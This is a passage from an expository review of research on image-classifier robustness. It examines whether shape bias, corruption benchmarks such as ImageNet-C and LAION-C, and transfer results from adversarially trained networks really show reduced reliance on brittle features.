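They then calculated rank correlations between the results and several measures of what each network responds to. These included shape bias, low-frequency bias and high-frequency bias. The two frequency biases are the shares of its clean accuracy that a network keeps when it receives only coarse detail or only fine detail. The last measure was the critical band, the range of spatial frequencies in which added noise stops a network from recognising objects. Networks have wider critical bands than people,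 whose band is about one octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency is twice its lowest.

Fixing the architecture matters because it can affect both shape bias and corruption robustness. Hesse and colleagues compared 326 networks with many architectures and found a correlation of 0.61 between the two measures. In matched groups, transformers, which compare patches from all over an image, had a higher shape bias than CNNs (0.32 against 0.29) and kept more of their clean accuracy under corruption (0.69 against 0.62). Training on a larger version of ImageNet also raised both measures. Differences in architecture and training data can therefore produce a correlation across the whole collection even if shape bias has no effect on robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper removed both influences by using one architecture and excluding networks trained on extra data.

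*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that networks with a stronger shape bias were more accurate on ordinary photographs when the networks differed only in architecture, but less accurate when they differed only in training.

In Gavrikov and Keuper's collection, too, shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training, it had a moderate positive correlation with the concept tests and none with the robustness tests. The correlation with the concept tests is unsurprising, since they include sketches, which keep an object's shape but omit most of its texture.

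The frequency measures predicted little better. Across all the networks, low-frequency bias correlated meaningfully only with accuracy under attack. High-frequency bias correlated positively with accuracy on every group of tests except attacks, which fits poorly with the idea that high corruption accuracy indicates less use of fine detail. However, the effect levels off quickly, and even the best network recognised only about 9% of images from fine detail alone. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that such detail may help through accidental regularities in the datasets. Networks with a narrower critical band tended to do better on everything except attacks, though there were many outliers. The band's position on the frequency scale did not correlate with any of the results.

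They also say that their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal effect. Two things can correlate because one training method changes both. It is also possible that relying on shape helps with corruptions, but the training that encourages it lowers accuracy for another reason and cancels the benefit.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks followed different trends from the other networks, so Gavrikov and Keuper analysed them separately. The table shows those trained with a limit on how much each pixel could change. All figures are percentages.

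| Training budget | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 75.8 | 40.9 | 18.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 37 | 73.7 | 40.1 | 65.1 |
| 1/255 | 45 | 72.0 | 38.8 | 66.4 |
| 2/255 | 54 | 69.1 | 37.5 | 65.3 |
| 4/255 | 62 | 63.9 | 33.7 | 61.2 |
| 8/255 | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 | 52.6 |

Shape bias rises steadily with the budget, while attack accuracy rises and then falls. The budget drives the values in every column, so within this group a correlation with shape bias is largely a correlation with the budget. Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that these networks share all their other training settings and are far more alike than the other networks in the collection.

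A high shape bias may not mean the same thing in adversarially robust networks. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) traced their robustness partly to smooth filters that block pixel-level noise. It also found that individual units in the networks detected simple features that can serve both shape and texture, and favoured neither strongly. Such a network may score highly on the cue-conflict test because its filters suppress texture, without having learned more about whole outlines.

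Attack accuracy correlated with few of the other tests. Networks that are accurate in general tend to do well on most of those tests. Across the 48 networks, accuracy on ImageNet photographs had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding attacks and stylised images. Attack accuracy doesn't follow this pattern because the highest-scoring networks were all adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Attacks are also tailored to each network's weak points, whereas the other tests use the same images for every network.

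Hesse and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between attack robustness and corruption robustness across their 326 networks. The correlation was negative among CNNs and positive among transformers. In a smaller collection similar to that of an earlier study, it was 0.65. Whether the two kinds of robustness go together thus depends heavily on which networks a study includes.

### Style changes and noise

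Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, found that shape bias can accompany a gain in one kind of robustness and a loss in another. They trained 39 ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each time adding copies of the images altered in a different way, such as by rotation, blur, rain or a change in brightness. They tested the networks on 17 sets of images, five with a changed style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and twelve with noise, blur or similar damage.

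As shape bias rose across the networks, accuracy on the noise group fell, which is the opposite of what the shape explanation predicts. Accuracy on the style changes usually rose, but this is partly because the cue-conflict images are one of the five style sets and are also used to measure shape bias. A network that follows shape on those images therefore scores higher on both.

The trade-off has exceptions. Adding sideways-shifted images raised accuracy from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group and from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group. Golpayegani and colleagues suggest an explanation unrelated to shape or texture: ImageNet objects usually sit near the centre of the picture, so a network benefits from seeing them elsewhere.

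They also criticise Mummadi and colleagues for reducing shape to edges, which convey little when something hides part of an object. This is a fair criticism of the experiment. They are mistaken, however, that it covered only a few corruptions, since it covered all 15 in ImageNet-C.

### Doubts about the measure

Shape bias might fail to predict corruption accuracy because the cue-conflict test measures it badly. Burgert and colleagues, who used a cue-removal experiment to dispute that ImageNet networks are biased towards texture, point out that the texture in these images often includes colour and pieces of outline. They also suspect that the human score is too high, because people answered by clicking on icons that resemble silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues had asked another group to ignore shape and choose the texture, and that group still showed a substantial shape bias. But the group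 used the same icons, so its result doesn't rule out that the icons raised the human score.

Kim and colleagues object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise when a network gets worse at recognising textures and no better at recognising shapes. The test also considers only a small set of labels. When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 ImageNet labels, networks on average named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. People in their study recognised the shape in 78% of the images and the texture in 42%.

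Their replacement test shows outlines and textures in separate images and scores each cue by the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels. A correct label ranked second scores 1/2. Across 32 ResNet-50 networks, those with higher clean accuracy tended to score higher on both cues, so a network can use shape more without using texture less. Adversarial training significantly raised shape bias on the cue-conflict test but did not significantly change the balance between the two new scores.

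The new test also has limits. Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that each training method has the effect they expected. The two cues never compete in one image, so the scores measure what a network can recognise more than what it relies on in a normal photograph.

A different measure may predict robustness better. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) breaks images down into separate cues and reports that scores based on them correlate strongly with average robustness to corruptions. However, this correlation is open to the same doubts about cause.

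### Better corruption accuracy without more use of shape

Some networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection differ widely in corruption accuracy but have nearly the same shape bias. PixMix is a training method that mixes photographs with intricate pictures such as fractals. The newer recipe in the table combines longer training with several kinds of augmentation. The figures are percentages.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C |
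|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| PixMix | 23 | 77.4 | 51.9 |
| Newer recipe | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 |
| Stylised images only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 |

The best network on ImageNet-C, trained with two strong forms of augmentation, has a fairly high shape bias, so the two can occur together. But PixMix raised corruption accuracy by nearly 11 points with almost no change in shape bias, and the newer recipe raised it by 9 points while shape bias fell. The shape explanation still fails after adjusting for clean accuracy. The PixMix network keeps 0.67 of its clean accuracy under corruption and the stylised-only network 0.66, although their shape biases are 23% and 81%. Corruption accuracy can therefore improve without the network relying more on shape.

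## When the model has already seen the corruption

Several of the networks that do best on ImageNet-C were trained on heavily altered photographs. Their accuracy is evidence about their features only if those photographs were unlike the test images (the third premise of the argument from corruption accuracy).

Suppose a network recognises cats by the fine detail of their whiskers. Blur turns the whiskers into a faint smear, and a network that has never seen a blurred cat will miss the cat. If the training data include blurred cats, the network can learn that the smear also indicates a cat. Its accuracy under blur rises, but it still uses the whiskers in sharp pictures, and noise or a small adversarial change can still make it misclassify the image.

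The robustness a model gains from training on a corruption can be very narrow. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of ResNet-50 on 16 everyday categories, each with a different distortion. The copies beat people on the distortions they had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to a person much like uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. But a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing under uniform noise.

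Training on more distortions did not help networks handle an unseen one. Two networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but labelled only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the one type of noise missing from their training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeds 70%. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) cites these experiments as evidence of a large gap between networks and people.

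Training on one corruption does sometimes help with others, as Rusak and colleagues' noise training did.

### Similarity between augmentations and corruptions

Researchers usually guard against exposure by keeping the exact test corruptions out of the training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that this is not enough. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures overlaid with shifted, sheared or rotated copies of themselves. None of these networks had seen motion blur, but they were much more accurate under it than a network trained on clean images. Overlaying shifted copies produces an effect that looks like blur. Augmentations that changed only colours did not help.

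To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe every image change $t$, whether augmentation or corruption, by its average effect on the penultimate layer of a network trained without special augmentation:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat{f}(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$. Two changes are similar if they shift these outputs in the same direction by the same amount. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is then

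$$d(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 changes that the augmentation method produces. The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When the researchers trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

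They compared this distance with corruption error for 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine basic transformations. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions. Networks therefore tended to make fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training images.

The correlation stayed strong when the augmented images served only to recompute a trained network's normalisation statistics. Exposure to these images can therefore improve corruption accuracy without changing any learned filter.

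### A test set far from the old one

If networks do better because their training augmentations resemble the test corruptions, their advantage should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and the rippled distortion of light through water. They set the severities so that the new set, called ImageNet-C-bar, would be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network trained with ordinary augmentation. They settled on the selection method before looking at results for any other training method.

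The table gives ResNet-50's error in percent and the improvement over ordinary augmentation in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and DeepAugment alters an image's internal representation in another network.

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
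| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarially chosen noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new set. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly equal on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian kept an eighth of its improvement on the new set, while AugMix kept more than half. The new set is not simply harder, because five other networks, whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline. A transformer's error, for instance, fell from 44.5% to 41.1%.

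Even the remaining improvements depend on a few corruptions. Without checkerboards and one type of noise, the error is 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for ordinary augmentation. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only about two points on dark sparkles.

These results have two possible explanations. The networks may have learned to tolerate images like those in ImageNet-C while using the same features as before. Or they may have stopped using some brittle features, while the new corruptions destroy others. Either way, a large improvement on ImageNet-C does not show that a network relies less on brittle features in general.

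### Web-scale training data

For models trained on pictures from the web, researchers cannot control exposure to corruptions by choosing augmentations. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed examples, so a model trained on the collection has probably seen most of the effects in ImageNet-C. Even a small share of corrupted pictures may be enough to affect robustness at this scale too.

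Controlled experiments on the effect of web exposure have dealt with image style. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started with 201 million pictures from LAION and ImageNet. They removed the 8.3 million that resembled the sketches in a test set more closely than any ImageNet training picture does. Training CLIP without these pictures lowered its accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%.

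The pruning had left many other drawings in the data, so this result doesn't show that exposure matters little. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 7.9% of the LAION pictures were drawings, paintings or similar renditions. Pruning against six test sets at once had reduced this share only to 6.4%. CLIP did noticeably worse on renditions when it was trained on 57 million pictures that a classifier had identified as natural photographs.

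Removing near copies of the test images is a weak control, because a model can learn a style from pictures of other objects. A model may also learn blur and noise this way, but neither study filtered blurred or noisy images out of the training data.

### LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. Their benchmark, LAION-C, applies six of them, each at five intensities, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. They tested 58 vision models, two multimodal models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category.

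The table shows selected accuracies in percent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G is a large transformer with the best overall score, and this ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The last column shows the best human score for each distortion.

| Distortion | EVA-G | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour | 48.8 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
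| Vertical lines: picture redrawn in short strokes | 53.6 | 18.8 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched: displaced strips and colour channels | 70.8 | 20.8 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard: alternating light and dark squares | 97.2 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes: overlapping coloured figures | 81.0 | 21.2 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers: small patches of other pictures | 53.4 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
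| Mean | 67.5 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues offer two further signs that LAION-C images are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C images. Models classify them less accurately, and a standard measure of the difference between image collections puts LAION-C at a distance of about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The lower accuracy is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because distortions that destroy more information also make images harder to classify.

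Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large transformer on ImageNet photographs altered with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while its accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gain shows that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify the object, but the model may still have relied on brittle features. Li and colleagues suspect that it succeeded by using spurious ones.

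### What it means to beat people

A model that scores well on distortions it has probably never seen must use some cues that survive them. Such a score is better evidence of these cues than a high score on ImageNet-C, and it counts against the idea that the best models depend on a single fragile cue. Li and colleagues conclude that these models use many cues.

Those cues may not belong to the object. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest, so a model that beats people on these images may be recognising the background. Background cues are spurious but not necessarily brittle. LAION-C also includes no adversarial attacks, so a model with a high score could still rely on features that tiny, targeted changes can reverse.

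The models' mistakes also suggest that they work differently from people. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two observers are each right half the time, they would agree on 50% of the images by chance ($p_e$). If they agree on 70% ($p_o$), $\kappa$ is 0.4. Between models and people, $\kappa$ was no higher than about 0.45, similar to the values for older models. So models have become more accurate without their mistakes becoming noticeably more human-like.

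Even here, some models may have seen something similar in training. Li and colleagues suggest that certain models handle hidden objects well because they were trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, which resembles the stickers and shapes tests. The results only partly fit this explanation, since BEiT-v2, which was also trained this way, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

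### Newer multimodal models

More recent tests of models that answer questions about images also show uneven robustness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the set that depends more on the images, a strong change in brightness lowered the average accuracy of nine open models by 1.6 points, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging images or stretching them locally lowered the accuracy of individual models by up to 34 points.

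Saxena and colleagues suggest that these changes disrupt the small patches that most such models divide an image into, but they did not test this explanation against training exposure. Exposure could explain why turning a picture upside down lowers the score by 10.3 points, since few pictures on the web are upside down. However, flipping a picture can also change the correct answer to a question about positions.

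Accuracy may also stay stable because a model hardly uses the image. Removing the images lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points on the other set of questions, which tests specialist knowledge, compared with 46.7 points on the first set. A small loss under corruption on the specialist questions is therefore weak evidence about any visual features.

A net change in accuracy can also hide larger changes in the answers. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 849 questions chosen because corruption tends to change the answers. Corruption changed 12.0% of the answers from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so the net loss was only 7.2 points. Answers that stayed correct also lost a little support on average.

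### Choosing better tests

One remedy is to test on types of corruption that differ from everything used to develop a method. Mintun and colleagues object that ImageNet-C's four tuning corruptions look too much like the 15 test corruptions. They recommend splitting corruption types into dissimilar groups for development and testing, just as researchers already keep development and test images separate.

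Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, provide a way to check whether two corruptions are too alike. They train one network with corruption 1, another with corruption 2, and a standard network with neither. If $R_c^m$ is network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy, the overlap is

$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

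Each fraction divides the gain from training on the other corruption by the gain from training on the tested one. Suppose the standard network scores 0.6 under noise, training on noise raises the score to 0.9, and training on blur instead raises it to 0.75. The first fraction is then 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5. If the second fraction, for blur, is also 0.5, the overlap is 0.5.

The noises, blurs and pixelation in ImageNet-C overlap strongly, so the benchmark gives them extra weight. Laugros and colleagues also found two simple changes that overlap with none of the 15 corruptions: covering the edges of an image with a plain border and covering a square inside the image. They tested four ResNet-50 networks that beat the standard one on ImageNet-C. Three did worse than the standard network on both new changes, with Corruption Errors of 56 to 60 against 53 for the border and 69 to 72 against 63 for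 the square. The fourth, AugMix, scored 50 for the border and 63 for the square.

The overlap score is a limited remedy because it requires training a new network for every corruption and measures only whether training on one corruption helps with another. Two corruptions could destroy the same brittle feature and still have no overlap if a network learned a separate way to handle each.

Researchers can also check whether artificial corruptions predict accuracy on naturally different images. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlaps, built test sets with three corruptions from every category, and measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on them. These losses had an average correlation of 0.75 with the losses on five sets of naturally different images, compared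 with 0.70 for ImageNet-C. These test sets predicted losses on artistic renditions better than ImageNet-C did (0.71 against 0.57), but ImageNet-C better predicted losses on a newer collection of ordinary photographs (0.86 against 0.79).

Earlier studies disagreed about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it does when the two look alike, which could explain the disagreement because the studies used different images. Exposure is still a problem with natural images, because some of the 21 networks were trained on extra data that may have contained pictures resembling both the artificial and the natural test images.

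## The argument from transfer

Transfer tests avoid the choice of corruptions altogether, because they use unaltered photographs. Researchers usually compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one. The argument from transfer has three premises:

1. Brittle features are peculiar to the data on which the network was trained, while other features are general.
2. Accuracy on a new task measures how general a network's features are.
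3. Nothing else about the networks explains the difference in accuracy.

The conclusion is that the network which transfers better relies less on brittle features.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind premise 1 in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*. They argue that adversarial training keeps the features that don't depend on quirks of the source data, so the network does worse on that data but better elsewhere. For example, if most of the toucan pictures in ImageNet carried a faint pattern from one camera, the pattern would help a network recognise toucans in ImageNet but would be useless for telling flower species apart. A feature that responds to curved outlines could help with both tasks.

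The definition of a brittle feature does not guarantee that brittle features transfer worse than robust ones, because it covers only small changes to the image. The fine detail of a cat's whiskers could help to identify cats in any collection of photographs even though it is brittle, while the green field behind a dog is robust but may be peculiar to one collection.

Some evidence suggests that brittleness carries over to new tasks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested ImageNet networks on new tasks with their weights frozen. Networks that were easy to attack on ImageNet were usually also easy to attack on the new tasks. For one of the more resistant networks, attacks tailored to each image cut accuracy by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% on the new tasks. These results measure sensitivity to attack, so they do not show whether the brittle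 features helped to predict the new labels.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) offers some indirect support for premise 1. Across 36 models, attacks made with adversarially trained networks worked better against other networks than attacks made with standard networks. That would follow if adversarial training favours features that many networks share.

### Twelve tasks and four architectures

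In the main experiment, Salman and colleagues trained four network designs on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each design in the standard way and with nine adversarial budgets, from 0.01 to 5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, then transferred the networks to 12 tasks.

For each task, they chose the best design and training settings for both kinds of network, and the best budget for the adversarially trained ones. Because picking the highest of many noisy scores would exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training, they made these choices with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another, averaging ten trials. The table gives the results in percent.

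| Task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, adversarial | Full network, standard | Full network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Bird species | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
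| Car models | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
| Flower species | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Pet breeds | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Scenes | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

With fixed features, the adversarially trained networks scored higher on all 12 tasks, though by less than a quarter of a point on textures, flowers and pets. The average gain was 5.2 points, and the two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of the total gain.

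In full-network transfer, the average gain shrank to 0.8 points. The gain on CIFAR-100 fell from 21 points to 3, and the gain on cars disappeared. Full-network transfer can change the original features, so the fixed-feature results are better evidence about what the networks learned from ImageNet.

Salman and colleagues also used the networks as starting points for training models to locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines. On every such task, the best adversarially trained network was a better starting point than the standard one.

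### What the separate budgets show

If transfer accuracy tracked reliance on brittle features, networks trained with larger budgets should generally transfer better. But ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 3 transfers better than its standard counterpart on only three of the 12 tasks: the two CIFAR datasets and aircraft. Compared with standard training, this budget raises fixed-feature accuracy from 79.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10, but lowers it from 90.9% to 82.5% on pets and from 48.4% to 37.1% on birds.

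The smallest budget raises a different problem, because only an extremely fragile feature would fail under so small a change. In the widest design, a budget of 0.01 lifted accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 43.8% on aircraft. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, this budget changes each value by about 0.00003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than a hundredth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

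ImageNet accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. In the other three designs, the same budget changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by −1.6, +2.5 and −0.3 points. The jump in the widest network therefore seems more likely to come from an accidental difference between its training runs than from the loss of brittle features. Salman and colleagues report that extra width helps adversarially trained networks but not standard ones, in line with earlier work on standard networks. That finding does not explain why a budget of 0.01 would be enough to make the difference.

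The anomaly affects the main comparison, because the widest design with a budget of 0.05 or less has the highest fixed-feature score of any adversarially trained network on nine of the 12 tasks. In ResNet-50, even the best budget for each task brings much smaller gains on birds (48.4% to 49.2%), food (65.5% to 66.0%) and scenes (54.7% to 54.8%). The gains shrink less on aircraft (37.3% to 41.8%) and cars (44.5% to 47.3%), and those on the CIFAR datasets are large in every design.

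### Small target datasets

Utrera and colleagues examined how the benefit depends on the amount of data for the new task. They started from four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three adversarially trained. In each network, they replaced the last layer and retrained up to nine of the three-layer blocks before it, a middle ground between fixed-feature and full-network transfer. Retraining one to three blocks usually worked best.

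They repeated the procedure with random subsets of six target datasets and fine-tuned 14,400 networks in all. The table compares the standard network with the one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, after retraining three blocks. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy first and the adversarially trained network's second, in percent.

| Training images | House numbers | Japanese characters | CIFAR-10 |
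|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5 / 37.9 | 34.3 / 51.8 | 48.5 / 51.9 |
| 1,600 | 62.1 / 77.8 | 74.1 / 85.0 | 79.7 / 83.8 |
| 25,600 | 92.2 / 94.4 | 97.0 / 97.5 | 93.9 / 94.9 |
| All | 95.3 / 96.0 | 98.1 / 98.4 | 95.4 / 95.9 |

A network can't learn many new features from a hundred images, so its accuracy depends heavily on the features it already has. With so few images, the adversarially trained network is clearly more accurate than the standard one, although it was only 57.9% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. With all the training images, the two are nearly equally accurate. On the full set of house numbers, a network trained from random weights reached 96.5% and beat both, so accuracy on a large target dataset can be weak evidence about the source features.

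Utrera and colleagues then asked which training images mattered most for each prediction. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted slightly more during training:

$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})$$

The two gradients measure how each image's loss changes with the weights $\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Two images influence each other strongly if their gradients point in related directions.

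Utrera and colleagues computed these influence scores for networks fine-tuned on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images. The most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases for the adversarially trained network, compared with 55.1% for the standard network. The networks differed in accuracy by only about four percentage points, too little to explain this gap. The researchers infer that the adversarially trained network had learned more of the meaningful content that people recognise.

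However, the scores do not show which features the networks rely on. In one example, the most influential image for a blue car was another blue car in the adversarially trained network and a red truck in the standard one. Colour and rough layout could produce the match between the two blue cars even if the network had not learned what a car is.

Utrera and colleagues also credit the better transfer of adversarially trained networks to a preference for shape over texture. Salman and colleagues tested this explanation with networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a dataset that strongly favours the use of shape. These networks transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset compared, so a preference for shape is not enough to produce the benefit.

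### Source accuracy

Kornblith and colleagues found that standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. For two standard networks, a difference in transfer may therefore reflect only a difference in accuracy, and premise 3 fails.

Higher ImageNet accuracy cannot explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better than standard ones, because adversarial training lowers that accuracy, from 75.8% to 62.8% for a ResNet-50 trained with a perturbation budget of 3. Salman and colleagues propose that accuracy and robustness both help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy.

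To separate the two effects, they trained six further designs with the same budget of 3. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 66.1%. Across these networks, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in full-network accuracy on CIFAR-10 ($R^2 = 0.97$), compared with 79% for standard versions of the same designs. The correlation that Kornblith and colleagues reported thus returns once the budget is fixed. The fit is weaker on some other tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.72 on pets, compared with 0.87 for the standard versions.

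The other half of the proposal, that robustness helps when accuracy is held constant, is harder to test. An adversarially trained DenseNet-161 and a standard MobileNet-v2 have similar ImageNet accuracy, at 66.1% and 65.3%. The DenseNet transfers better on six of the seven tasks reported. But it is a large network and MobileNet-v2 is a small one designed for phones, so the two differ in size as well as robustness.

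All six adversarially trained networks, however, did better than the standard versions of the same designs on both CIFAR datasets. On the other five tasks, they did worse in 29 of 30 comparisons. If a budget of 3 makes features more general, the benefit is usually too small to outweigh the loss of accuracy, except on CIFAR.

### Image resolution

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, smaller than those in most of the other datasets, and researchers enlarge them to 224 by 224 to fit an ImageNet network. Each original pixel becomes a block of about 49 pixels, so the enlarged image contains almost no fine detail.

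Salman and colleagues suspected that this explains why large budgets suit CIFAR. They imagine a task in which one pixel is 0 for one class and $\delta$ for the other, and every other pixel is 0. A standard network's features can separate the classes for any $\delta$ above zero, but a network trained to ignore changes up to a budget $\varepsilon$ may fail if $\delta$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Enlarging the picture copies the difference into 49 pixels, which raises its $\ell_2$ size from $\delta$ to $\sqrt{49}\,\delta = 7\delta$. A network trained with a much larger budget can then still tell the classes apart.

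To test the idea, the researchers shrank the pictures of all 12 tasks to 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarged them. The table compares the percentages for standard ResNet-50 and the version trained with a budget of 3, both using fixed features.

| Task | Original pictures, standard | Original pictures, adversarial | Shrunken pictures, standard | Shrunken pictures, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
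| Caltech-101 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 56.6 | 78.9 |
| Flower species | 91.3 | 86.5 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Pet breeds | 90.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Bird species | 48.4 | 37.1 | 13.9 | 23.0 |

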